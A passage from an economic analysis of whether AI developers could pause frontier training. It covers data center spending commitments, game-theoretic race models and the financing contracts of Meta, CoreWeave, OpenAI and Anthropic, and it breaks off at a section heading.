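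Most of the large figures for AI spending are future payments. Of the totals given earlier, the $1 trillion has already been spent and the $3 trillion is still owed. Van Nieuwerburgh cites the credit rating agency Moody's, which counted $970 billion in lease commitments by the biggest cloud companies, $660 billion of it not on their balance sheets.

The United States has about 50 gigawatts of data centers in operation and 36 under construction, and developers have announced or planned up to 200 more for 2026 to 2032. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price for a 200-megawatt campus, building the full 200 gigawatts would cost $8.2 trillion. Adding that figure to the money already spent would greatly overstate current commitments.

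Companies have dropped or changed AI spending plans without much trouble. In April 2025 Microsoft said it was slowing or pausing some early projects, including $1 billion of planned construction in Licking County, Ohio, though it kept the land. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but the following February it agreed to invest $30 billion. Plans can also grow. In July 2026 Alphabet raised the top of its capital spending forecast for that year from $190 billion to $205 billion, CFO Dive reported.

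Local opposition can stop a project that its developer still wants to build. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. It also cites an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause in construction.

Even a signed contract may let a company withdraw. Meta began building its Hyperion data center in Louisiana in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl and became the tenant. Its leases start in 2029 and can be renewed every four years until 2049. Four years is about as long as a generation of computing equipment lasts. Meta can give up part or all of the site at each renewal, though it has guaranteed the owners a minimum value if they then have to sell. This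 arrangement is a weaker commitment than a single 20-year lease, but leaving could still cost Meta billions of dollars.

### Moving compute from training to other work

Cloud companies rent out identical GB200 racks for training models and for serving them to customers. The main technical obstacles to switching a site between these uses are its location and how its chips are connected.

Training doesn't need quick responses, so companies often build training sites far from cities, where they can get power. Van Nieuwerburgh expects this to limit the conversion of these sites to serving customers, because customers who use a model directly want answers without delay. He includes AI agents among the uses that need quick responses, but an agent that spends an hour on a programming task loses almost nothing if each message takes a few hundredths of a second longer. Distance should matter less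 as more of the work people give AI takes minutes or hours.

Networking is harder to reuse. It makes up about 15% of the cost of computing equipment at a training campus, partly because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a training run. Serving a model usually needs only one rack or a few working together, so a campus that switched from training to serving would make little use of much of the network between its racks.

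Safety research can also use the chips during a pause. Researchers can test existing models, study how they work internally and train small experimental ones without training a more capable model. This work doesn't bring in money for rent or interest, so a developer that needs the revenue has to find more customers.

AI compute seems to have plenty of customers for now. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July 2026 that demand was still growing faster than the company's capacity, and Google's cloud revenue had risen 82% in a year. MacCarthy and Klaus argue that developers should shift computing power from training to serving, "which is where the revenue is in any case." They also doubt that demand will keep growing so quickly, because companies are turning to cheaper models and limiting employees' use of expensive ones.

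Figures for November 2026 partly support both views. Customers' paid use of large models rose 79% in a month, but the average price fell 39%, so total spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending had grown 40% in October.

One developer could probably move its chips from training to serving without affecting the market price much, but if many did so at once, prices would fall. Suppose developers use half of their computing power for training and move that half to serving, which doubles the supply. If customers double their use when the price halves, a B200 would rent for $4.76 an hour instead of $9.52, and total revenue would not change. If customers respond only half as strongly, the rent would have to fall to $2.38, and total revenue would halve.

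Running a GB200 rack costs $190,000 a year, or only about 30 cents an hour per chip, so the chips would keep running in either case. Each chip and its share of the building cost about $62,500, or $1.43 for every hour of a five-year life. The lower rent of $2.38 an hour would cover both costs and leave 65 cents, but interest and idle time could easily use that up, so the rent might not repay the investment.

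This weakens the earlier example, in which two developers kept an agreement to pause because each could earn another $25 billion by serving customers. If all developers move their chips to serving customers and total revenue doesn't change, they would not each earn the extra $25 billion. Fast growth in demand would eventually provide that revenue, but perhaps not in time to pay the first year's bills.

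### Gartner's estimate of spending at risk

In October 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) put the AI infrastructure spending at risk of impairment by the end of 2030 at over $3.5 trillion. An impairment is a write-down a company makes when it no longer expects an asset to earn back its recorded value. The estimate assumes that AI providers keep spending at their current pace, which Gartner expects to bring the total for 2025 through 2030 to $7.5 trillion.

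Gartner calculated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue over the period to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). This estimate is far gloomier than a one-year payback time, but it covers everything the industry plans to build by 2030, while the one-year figure applies to chips fully rented out during a shortage.

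Two of its assumptions make the shortfall look larger than the losses some companies would suffer. A data center that returns 8% a year falls short of Gartner's target but may still earn enough to repay its lenders. Gartner also assumes that data center owners receive no more than 30% of the revenue from AI products and services, with the rest going to whoever sells them. Alphabet owns data centers and sells AI products, so it would keep much of the revenue that this calculation leaves out. Companies that only rent out chips don't have this extra revenue, and Gartner considers them more exposed.

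Most of the estimate is also money that nobody has spent yet, since about $6 trillion of the $7.5 trillion falls between 2027 and 2030. A developer that stopped buying equipment now would avoid its share of those later losses, except where it has already signed contracts it can't cancel.

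## Whether rival AI developers back off or build more

A developer that sees a competitor order chips might decide that it needs more chips too. The argument about AI spending instead assumes that developers react like the rival in Dixit's model, by producing less when they see the incumbent's capacity.

### Substitutes and complements

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) named the two reactions. Firms' actions are strategic substitutes if a more aggressive move by one firm, such as raising output or cutting its price, reduces what another would gain by being a little more aggressive itself. They are strategic complements if the move increases that gain. The distinction depends on how the move changes the other firm's profit on its next unit, not its total profit. For example, a competitor's new data center may take customers from a developer and still make the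 developer's own next data center more valuable, if the developer needs one to win those customers back.

Suppose two developers have 20 units of compute each. When one changes its amount, the other's best amount changes by half as much, in the opposite direction if the two amounts are substitutes and in the same direction if they are complements.

| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
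|---|---|---|
| One developer adds 6 units | The other cuts 3, so the total rises by 3 | The other adds 3, so the total rises by 9 |
| One developer cuts 6 units | The other adds 3, so the total falls by 3 | The other cuts 3, so the total falls by 9 |

If rivals scale back when a developer builds more, its commitment to build deters them, but they will also expand when it pauses. Pausing alone then sets the developer back and is less useful. If rivals match what the developer builds, its commitment speeds up the race instead of deterring them, but they could also follow it in pausing.

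Whether one developer's new compute leads rivals to back off or build more probably depends on its use. Capacity for serving customers is closer to a substitute, because adding it lowers the price of compute and reduces what everyone else's next chip earns. Training compute is closer to a complement, at least while two developers are nearly level, because customers can switch to whichever model is better. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, argues that scale races reinforce themselves when each gain in capability is worth more than the last. In its model, competition also restrains scaling by cutting profit margins, which makes developers more careful about energy costs unless the market is strong enough to keep margins high.

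### When it pays to hold back

In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out when a firm should invest more or less than it would if its rivals ignored the investment. An investment makes a firm "tough" if it leads the firm to compete harder afterwards, as a plant with low running costs does, and "soft" if it leads the firm to compete less hard.

| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
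|---|---|---|
| Investing makes the firm tough | Overinvest ("top dog") | Underinvest ("puppy dog") |
| Investing makes the firm soft | Underinvest ("lean and hungry look") | Overinvest ("fat cat") |

*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* applies these labels to Philips, which had to decide in 1982 whether to build a CD plant in the United States when Sony might build one too. As a top dog, Philips would build a large plant to keep Sony out. As a puppy dog, it would build nothing, so that Sony had no reason to build either. A fat cat might spend on winning loyal customers. It would then prefer keeping its price high for them to competing for the rest, which lets its rival keep prices high too. Rasmusen (2001) points out that this works only if the rival's later advertising can't reach those customers.

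The table assumes that the rival will stay in the market. A firm trying to keep a newcomer out should overinvest whenever investing makes it a tougher competitor, even if the two would compete on price, as the Nobel Prize (2014) background paper on Tirole's work explains. The large AI developers are already in the market, so the table applies to them.

A small example shows why a firm using the "puppy dog" strategy holds back from investing. Two firms sell similar products, and each sells 60 units, plus one for every dollar by which its price is below its rival's. With running costs of $12 a unit, both charge $72 and earn $3,600. One of them can pay $600 to cut its running cost to zero. If its rival kept charging $72, the firm would lower its price to $66 and earn $4,356, a gain of $756, which is more than the investment costs. But a rival that sees the investment expects a lower price and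 cuts its own to $68. The firm then charges $64 and earns $4,096, a gain of only $496, which is less than the investment costs. The firm should therefore invest only if it can keep the investment secret.

Unlike the incumbent in Dixit's model, the firm here does better to hide its capacity. AI developers heavily publicize their data centers, but this is only weak evidence that they expect rivals to back off, because they also want to impress investors, customers and the engineers they hope to hire.

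Bulow and colleagues show that quantity competition and price competition can each produce either strategic substitutes or strategic complements, depending on the shape of demand. The kind of competition is therefore not enough to infer substitutes from quantity competition or complements from price competition. *Strategic Investment in an Industry with a Competitive Product Market* (Dixon, 1985) does find that investment differs with the kind of competition. Firms that can't influence the price once their plant is in place build too little of it, to keep the price up, whereas firms that compete on quantity build too much.

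Uncertainty is another reason to hold back. *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016) gives an example in which equipment costs 50 cents a unit today and will cost either 10 or 90 cents later. A firm that must buy everything now or everything later expects to earn 46% more by waiting, even though it gives up the chance to lead. If it can build in stages, it does best to buy about a fifth as much now and decide on the rest later. An AI developer can do something similar by securing land and power early and ordering chips when it needs them.

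Even successful deterrence may only delay a rival's entry. In *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment*, Huberts, Dawid and colleagues (2015) modeled a market with growing demand, where a newcomer eventually enters no matter how much the incumbent has built. The incumbent can delay this by investing sooner, and it builds less than it would without the threat of entry. If firms can't choose the size of the investment, the newcomer builds first instead, because it has no existing sales to lose.

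### When a follower gives up

In these models, firms compete on price and quantity. If being first brings a large prize, a rival's response also depends on how far behind it is and whether it can catch up.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will usually buy or invent a new technology before a challenger can. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and each firm would earn $40 million if a newcomer patented a competing product. The patent is worth $40 million a year to the newcomer but $60 million to the monopolist, which will therefore spend more to get it. This assumes that whoever spends more is certain to win. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) found that the result reverses when spending more only improves the odds of winning. The monopolist keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less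 reason to hurry, and the challenger invests more.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, examines when a follower should drop out of a race. In one of its models, firms advance step by step and each sees the other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the first of two developers to build a new AI system wins $100 billion and the other gets nothing. In each period, a developer can take one step for $10 billion or two for $30 billion. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

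- If they are level with one step to go, both spend $30 billion and expect to come out $20 billion ahead. They would expect $40 billion each if both went slowly, but then either could win outright by going faster.
- If the leader has one step to go and the follower has two, the follower drops out 60% of the time and otherwise spends $30 billion trying to catch up. The leader can't tell which it will do, and goes fast 40% of the time.
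- If the follower is two or more steps behind, it gives up, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace.

A follower may stay in the race because it might catch up before the leader notices. As the time the leader takes to notice shrinks to nothing, even a slight lead is enough to make the follower quit. A follower may also stay in if the race has separate stages and a breakthrough could put it ahead. Both reasons keep followers in the AI race. Developers can see each other's data centers years before they open, but they know much less about each other's unreleased models, and a new training method can make up for having less compute.

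*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about new model releases. A developer whose rivals keep pace with it does best to either jump ahead or fall back rather than stay level.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also models safety precautions. Each team's progress is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's precautions, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's safe victory would be half as good as its own. A leader with an advantage of 0.1 can then take precautions of only 0.2, because if it took more, the follower would do better to cut its own precautions and win. With an advantage of 0.3, the leader can take precautions of 0.6. If the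 teams regard losing as no better than a disaster, the leader's precautions fall to 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

| Model | Prize | What a lead does | What rivals can see | How they respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Newbery | Monopoly profit instead of a shared market | Guarantees victory | Enough to know they would lose | Stay out |
| Reinganum | Same, but the date of invention is uncertain | Nothing, since luck can favor either firm | Only the final success | Challenger invests more than the monopolist |
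| Fudenberg and colleagues | Everything goes to the winner | Lasts unless the follower leapfrogs | Past progress, after a delay | Spend heavily if close, quit if far behind |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Winning, with losers caring who wins | Leaves room for precautions | Nothing, their own capability, or everyone's | Cut precautions |

In these models, a developer's capacity is most likely to make small competitors give up and least likely to deter the few competitors with nearly as much capacity, whose restraint would matter most in a pause.

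### What developers have done

Some followers did give up. In 2024, the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, three startups that had trained their own large models, left for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The startups turned to other work or to models built by others. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have required raising a great deal of money. These cases are consistent with followers dropping out when they see how much their rivals can spend, but a startup could run short of money for its next model even if no rival were ahead of it.

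The largest companies kept building. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, up from about $39 billion in 2024. Meta could hardly have drawn up such a budget in three days, so at most Stargate affected when Meta announced it.

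Microsoft came closest to backing off. In February 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the industry to overbuild, and that he was looking forward to leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028 because prices would fall. A company should reason this way if compute is a strategic substitute. The next month, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped data center projects totaling about two gigawatts in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Expanding when a rival retreats is also what companies would do if compute were a strategic substitute, but Google and Meta may have just wanted sites with power, which were scarce, and would have taken them from anyone. Microsoft didn't retreat for long, and by October 2026 it was one of the five companies behind the $3 trillion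 in future commitments.

Executives often say that building too little is riskier than building too much. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors this in July 2024. In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the company ran a bigger risk by moving too slowly and missing superintelligence. He was at least partly worried about rivals reaching it first.

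But a company with no rivals could also prefer to build too much. If each missing unit of capacity costs it $3 in lost profit and each idle unit costs it $1, it should build until there is only a 25% chance that demand will exceed its capacity. Competition strengthens this preference, since customers who can't get service may leave for good. Meta's leaders also seem not to have regarded the spending as irreversible. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that, at worst, the company would slow construction until it needed all the capacity it had already built.

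Developers all learn about demand from much the same evidence, so their spending can rise together even if they aren't matching each other. Suppose the best amount of compute for each of two developers is 30 units minus half of what its rival has. Each then builds 20. If both become more optimistic about demand and the 30 doubles to 60, each builds 40. Now suppose the best amount is 10 units plus half of what the rival has. Each again builds 20, and if optimism doubles the 10 to 20, each again builds 40. Compute is a strategic substitute in the first case and a strategic complement in the second, but an outsider would see the same figures in both.

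There are also very few companies to compare. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied about 500 large American companies over ten years in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, and found that the technology sector's very large capital spending came from fewer than half a dozen of them over two years. To learn how rivals respond, a researcher would need something that held back one developer without changing anyone's view of demand. Local votes against data centers might do this. If rivals speed up projects elsewhere after a vote blocks one developer's site, that would suggest the developers' investments are substitutes, and if they slow down, that would suggest complements.

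So far there is little evidence that visible capacity makes the largest rivals build less. They might have built even more if their competitors had built nothing, but nobody has shown that.

### Once both have built

A developer is in the worst position to slow down unilaterally when its rival has built a similar amount of compute. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a leader relaxes once it is two steps ahead, and in the safety model a larger lead lets a developer take more precautions. If both developers double their compute, neither gains a lead, and each has chips on hand for its next training run.

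Having those chips also makes a pause easier to reverse. Fudenberg and colleagues assume in their basic model that a firm that stops research must leave the race, but a developer that keeps its chips and staff can start training again within weeks. It therefore risks less by pausing first. The pause will also reassure its rival less, because the rival knows the developer could resume quickly.

Idle chips make it cheaper for a developer to break a joint limit, but they also let the other developer retaliate faster, which could help the two keep the limit. Fudenberg and Tirole showed in 1983 that firms can hold back from investing because each expects that, if it invests more, all of them will end up investing much more and earning less. In the earlier example of two developers that agree to pause, one that cheats gains $20 billion a year until the other responds, and then loses $5 billion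 a year while both train. If the response takes a year, four years of losses cancel the gain. If the other developer notices within three months and has chips ready, the gain is only $5 billion, and one year of losses cancels it.

This works only if each side can tell what the other is doing, and models differ on whether that information helps. *Racing to the precipice* found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so they can use the information only to race more closely, while teams in the newer model can respond as the race goes on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a developer's internal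 capabilities only after a delay, which seems realistic. A developer could count its rival's data centers accurately and still learn too late that the rival had resumed training.

Capacity also affects the terms of an agreement. The two developers expect to earn $45 billion each if talks fail, and to have $100 billion to divide if talks succeed. Splitting the $10 billion gain equally gives them $50 billion each. Suppose one developer builds more before the talks, so that it would earn $55 billion and the other $35 billion if talks failed. An equal split of the gain then gives it $60 billion and the other $40 billion. Both therefore have a reason to build before negotiating, even if both want the limit. Setting each developer's allowance in proportion to the compute it owns would add to that incentive, unless the agreement used figures from before the talks began.

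Fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to produce an agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if everyone would bear the cost of a disaster equally, whoever caused it, that cost cancels out of each developer's decision about whether to move first. This holds only if the danger is about the same whichever developer moves first. If one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely, that developer has a reason to hold back even while the other continues.

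The paper also finds that developers could remove the incentive to race by sharing the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner of the $100 billion race had to give the loser a third of the prize. Two developers with one step left would then both go slowly, because each would expect a net gain of $40 billion, compared with about $37 billion if it rushed to win and $33 billion if it stopped and let the other finish.

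## What the financing contracts require if a developer pauses

In the models above, a developer that slows down may lose a prize, but it owes nobody money. Real developers have signed long leases and service contracts, and their suppliers have borrowed against the expected payments. Whether anyone could force a paused developer to resume training depends on what it has promised besides payment and what happens if it can't pay.

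### Who borrows and who bears the loss

The simplest way for a company to borrow is to sell bonds. The company owns whatever it buys with the money, usually pledges no particular asset, and owes interest regardless of how its projects turn out. In September 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in a single day to fund data centers for OpenAI, according to *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe its bondholders.

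Bonds often come with covenants, which are promises that let lenders take steps such as demanding early repayment if the borrower breaks them. The covenants CoreWeave reported for one of its bonds restrict dividends, investments, asset sales and mergers. These restrictions help keep cash and equipment available to repay bondholders, and none depends on how customers use the chips.

Technology companies also finance data centers through special purpose vehicles, separate companies that each own one project and borrow against it. Quinn Emanuel reports that technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets this way in under two years. Investors lent $38 billion through such vehicles for two Oracle data centers in Texas and Wisconsin.

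A developer can also sign a take-or-pay contract with a cloud company, under which the developer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the service. The cloud company then borrows against the contract and its own chips. If lenders doubt that the developer will pay, a richer company may offer a backstop, a promise to pay or take over the contract if the developer doesn't pay.

| Form of finance | Who borrows | Who owns the asset | What lenders rely on | What counts as default | Who bears the loss |
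|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds | The company | The company | All its income | A missed payment, broken covenant or bankruptcy | Shareholders, then bondholders |
| Special purpose vehicle with a lease | The vehicle | The vehicle | The building and the tenant's rent | Mainly a missed payment by the vehicle | Its shareholders, then its lenders, unless the tenant has guaranteed the value |
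| Chip-backed loan | A subsidiary of a cloud company | The subsidiary | The chips and customer contracts | A missed payment, too little income or a lost contract | The cloud company, then lenders |
| Take-or-pay contract | Often the supplier | The supplier | The customer's promise | The customer doesn't pay | The supplier, then its lenders |
| Backstop | Whoever receives the support | The same borrower | The backer's promise | Someone else's failure to pay triggers it | The backer, up to a limit |

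### Meta's right to leave Hyperion

A financing vehicle named Beignet raised about $27 billion in October 2025 for Hyperion, the Louisiana data center that Meta will rent from its joint venture with Blue Owl. That was roughly 90% of the project's value. Meta doesn't directly owe this debt, but Beignet will repay its lenders out of Meta's rent. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that Beignet will have only $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments due in a given period, a debt service coverage ratio of 1.12. If the cash fell by more than about 11%, Beignet wouldn't have enough to make its payments in full.

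A four-year lease is short for a data center of this size; the property news site Bisnow puts the usual minimum at ten years. Meta made up for it by guaranteeing the site's minimum value, through what is called a residual value guarantee. The guarantee was decisive in attracting lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Lenders are relying on Meta more than on the building, and the rating agency S&P rated the debt A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

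Meta announced that the guarantee is capped and lasts for the first 16 years of operations. If the leases start in 2029 as planned, Meta can leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and the guarantee should cover all four dates. If Meta renews in 2045, it owes rent until 2049, when Beignet's debt matures.

Suppose that in 2033 the guaranteed minimum is $20 billion and the rent for another four years would be $12 billion.

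- If the site sells for $22 billion, Meta leaves without paying anything.
- If it sells for $14 billion, Meta pays $6 billion to leave. That is $6 billion less than the rent, so Meta should renew only if it expects the site to earn more than $6 billion over the four years, after running costs. (This ignores anything it might owe under the guarantee later.)

So Meta has a right to leave, but the cost depends on what others will pay for the site. It would be low during a shortage of data centers and high if every developer wanted to leave at once. The guarantee could cost Meta at most $28 billion, slightly more than the debt. Hudson Labs reports that Meta put its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.95 billion at the end of 2025, including its lease commitments and the money it has invested or still expects to invest. Meta would lose that much only if the site were worth almost nothing.

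Meta also pays for this arrangement while it stays. Beignet's debt yields 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt, which Meta will cover through higher rent. The extra interest buys Meta some flexibility, but he thinks the main benefit is keeping the debt off its balance sheet, because investors value Meta more like a software company than an owner of infrastructure.

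If Meta stopped training models after Hyperion opened, it would owe the same rent as before. It could leave the lease almost at once if it paused just before a renewal, but would have to keep paying for almost four years if it paused just after one.

Meta has since repeated the arrangement in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by the investment firm BlackRock. The debt is $12.5 billion, and the guarantee starts at about $13 billion but declines over time, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. Leaving should therefore become cheaper for Meta as the site ages, unless the site's value falls faster than the guarantee. Both sites depend on Meta as their tenant. Schmedders notes that when S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it also lowered its outlook on the vehicles that had borrowed for each site.

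### CoreWeave's loans against chips

CoreWeave usually borrows through subsidiaries. A subsidiary buys chips, rents them to customers and uses the fees to repay its lenders. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can seize nearly everything it owns. CoreWeave arranged three such loans in 2026.

| | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loan | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
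| Floating interest rate, above a benchmark | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Minimum coverage ratio | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| CoreWeave's own guarantee | Only for specified "bad acts" | Full | Full |
| Final repayment | March 2032 | November 2031 | About 2031 |
| Customer contracts behind the loan | Last as long as the loan | Last as long as the loan | End about two years earlier, on average |

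The March loan relied on contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) for that loan, a filing that reports major events to investors, describes a low rate and little backing from CoreWeave itself. Lenders probably accepted these terms because of the Meta contracts. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) for the May loan describes a full guarantee and a larger cushion of income.

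Kirkland &amp; Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) explains that the August loan was the first to last longer than the contracts behind it. The loan runs for about five years, but the average contract must last only about three. When those contracts end, CoreWeave will need renewals or new customers to repay the rest. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that Moody's and Fitch rated the loan below investment grade.

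Lenders gain rights when the coverage ratio falls below the required 1.35, well before CoreWeave runs out of money. If a subsidiary earns $150 million after running costs in a period when it owes lenders $100 million, its ratio is 1.5. If its income drops to $120 million, it can still pay in full, but its ratio falls to 1.2, which is below the requirement.

Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the contract for the May loan, CoreWeave could fix the low ratio by putting another $15 million into the subsidiary. Lenders can't demand early repayment because of the low ratio until the deadline for adding the money has passed. After an initial period with no limit, CoreWeave can use this remedy in at most three months out of any four, so it can support a subsidiary through a temporary shortfall but not indefinitely.

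The agreement lists fourteen events of default, and none of them mentions training AI models. These are the ones that matter most for a pause:

- The subsidiary misses a payment of principal, or leaves interest unpaid for three business days. CoreWeave can still prevent a default by adding money in time.
- A customer contract or data center lease ends early. The agreement allows no time to find a replacement, though a contract that simply expires doesn't count.
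- Such a contract is "suspended or enjoined", for instance by a court. The subsidiary then has 90 days to replace it with a similar contract with a comparable customer.
- The subsidiary fails to repay another large debt, or breaks its terms so that the debt falls due early. Lawyers call this a cross-default clause, because trouble with one debt counts as a default on another.
- CoreWeave's business changes hands in a way that the agreement defines as a change in control.

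After a default, lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. If this happens in the second year after signing, the subsidiary also owes a 2% premium, or $62 million on the full $3.1 billion. CoreWeave has guaranteed the May and August loans, so if one subsidiary fails, CoreWeave could have to spend cash it needs to support another.

These terms make CoreWeave vulnerable to the decisions of a few customers. Microsoft alone provided about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, according to Schmedders. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* reports that Nvidia has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under a $6.3 billion order that lasts until April 13, 2032. The order outlasts the March loan by two weeks, but it is worth less than half of the $14.2 billion that CoreWeave could borrow under the three loans. If many developers paused at once, Nvidia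 would have to buy more unused capacity while selling fewer chips.

### What OpenAI owes CoreWeave

Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, OpenAI reserves equipment for its exclusive use and gets "the right to access and use the Services", but it doesn't promise to use them for training or anything else. It does have to pay the fees in its orders, and it can't withhold them to settle another dispute with CoreWeave.

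Either side can end the agreement if the other goes bankrupt or fails to correct a serious breach. If CoreWeave ends it because OpenAI hasn't paid, OpenAI still owes an amount set by a formula that CoreWeave removed from the published version. CoreWeave must use its best efforts to sell or transfer the servers, and must deduct the proceeds from OpenAI's bill. As with Hyperion, leaving therefore costs less when other buyers want the equipment.

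The agreement treats a government order differently from a voluntary pause. Its force majeure clause excuses a party that can't perform because of events outside its control, including "government actions or restrictions". The clause doesn't excuse payments, but OpenAI doesn't have to pay for services that CoreWeave fails to provide. If the interruption lasts 30 days in a row, OpenAI can cancel the affected order and get back any fees it prepaid for services it never received.

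Whether OpenAI still owes the fees depends on whom the government orders to stop. If it forbids OpenAI to train new models, CoreWeave's chips are still available, so OpenAI probably still owes the fees. If it orders CoreWeave to shut down the chips, the fees stop and CoreWeave bears the loss, unless OpenAI caused the order by breaking the agreement. If CoreWeave had borrowed against that contract on the same terms as in May, it would have 90 days to replace the contract, which would be hard while it wasn't allowed to run the chips.

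Some contracts also have a change-in-law clause, which lets the parties adjust the price or withdraw if a new law makes the contract costly or illegal to carry out. The main text of OpenAI's agreement has no such clause, so a new law would have to qualify as a government restriction under the force majeure clause. Lawyers could argue about whether it does, because that clause refers to "unforeseeable" events. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* notes that in July 2026 US lawmakers proposed giving the government authority to shut down the most powerful models. A developer that signed the same wording today would find it harder to call a shutdown unforeseeable than OpenAI would have in 2025.

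### Anthropic's chips and data centers

Anthropic rents much of its equipment through longer chains of companies. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a vehicle named AI XPV Platform to finance more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The vehicle buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which manufactures the chips, supports $30 billion of the debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

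If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the senior lenders, who provided the $30 billion. Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The junior lenders, who provided the other $4.5 billion, get only what is left from the sale. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle owed the full amount:

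| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The real losses would probably be smaller, because the lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages and Anthropic's rent will steadily reduce the debt. Most of the senior lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while the junior lenders wanted 8.5%. That gap partly reflects Broadcom's promise and partly the senior lenders' right to be paid first.

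The backstop protects the lenders but doesn't allow Anthropic to stop paying. It could also weaken the effect of a pause. If Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom took over the lease, Broadcom would want a new user for the chips, most likely another AI developer. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and its partners already plan to finance equipment for OpenAI through the same platform.

Chicago Booth points out that Broadcom's promise is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because Broadcom's own business depends on selling AI chips. If one developer failed while demand was strong, Broadcom could probably sell or rent out the racks for a good price. But if several failed together, the racks would bring in less and Broadcom would owe more, while its own sales fell.

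Anthropic also needs buildings for its chips. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent five data centers for Anthropic's use, and the project companies that own them have borrowed about $15.2 billion. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, is building the one at Lake Mariner in New York State with $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75% interest. Anthropic will pay Fluidstack, Fluidstack will pay TeraWulf's project companies, and those companies will pay the bondholders.

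If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that ends the lease and reduces the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf, according to Quinn Emanuel. Fluidstack's initial lease lasts ten years, while Anthropic's lease on the chips lasts five. If Anthropic then returned the chips and didn't order more, rent on the building would still be due.

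Google's support at Lake Mariner takes effect for each lease only when that lease begins, which happens as TeraWulf finishes each building. Until then, the bondholders rely on TeraWulf to complete the work.

### How a pause could still end in default

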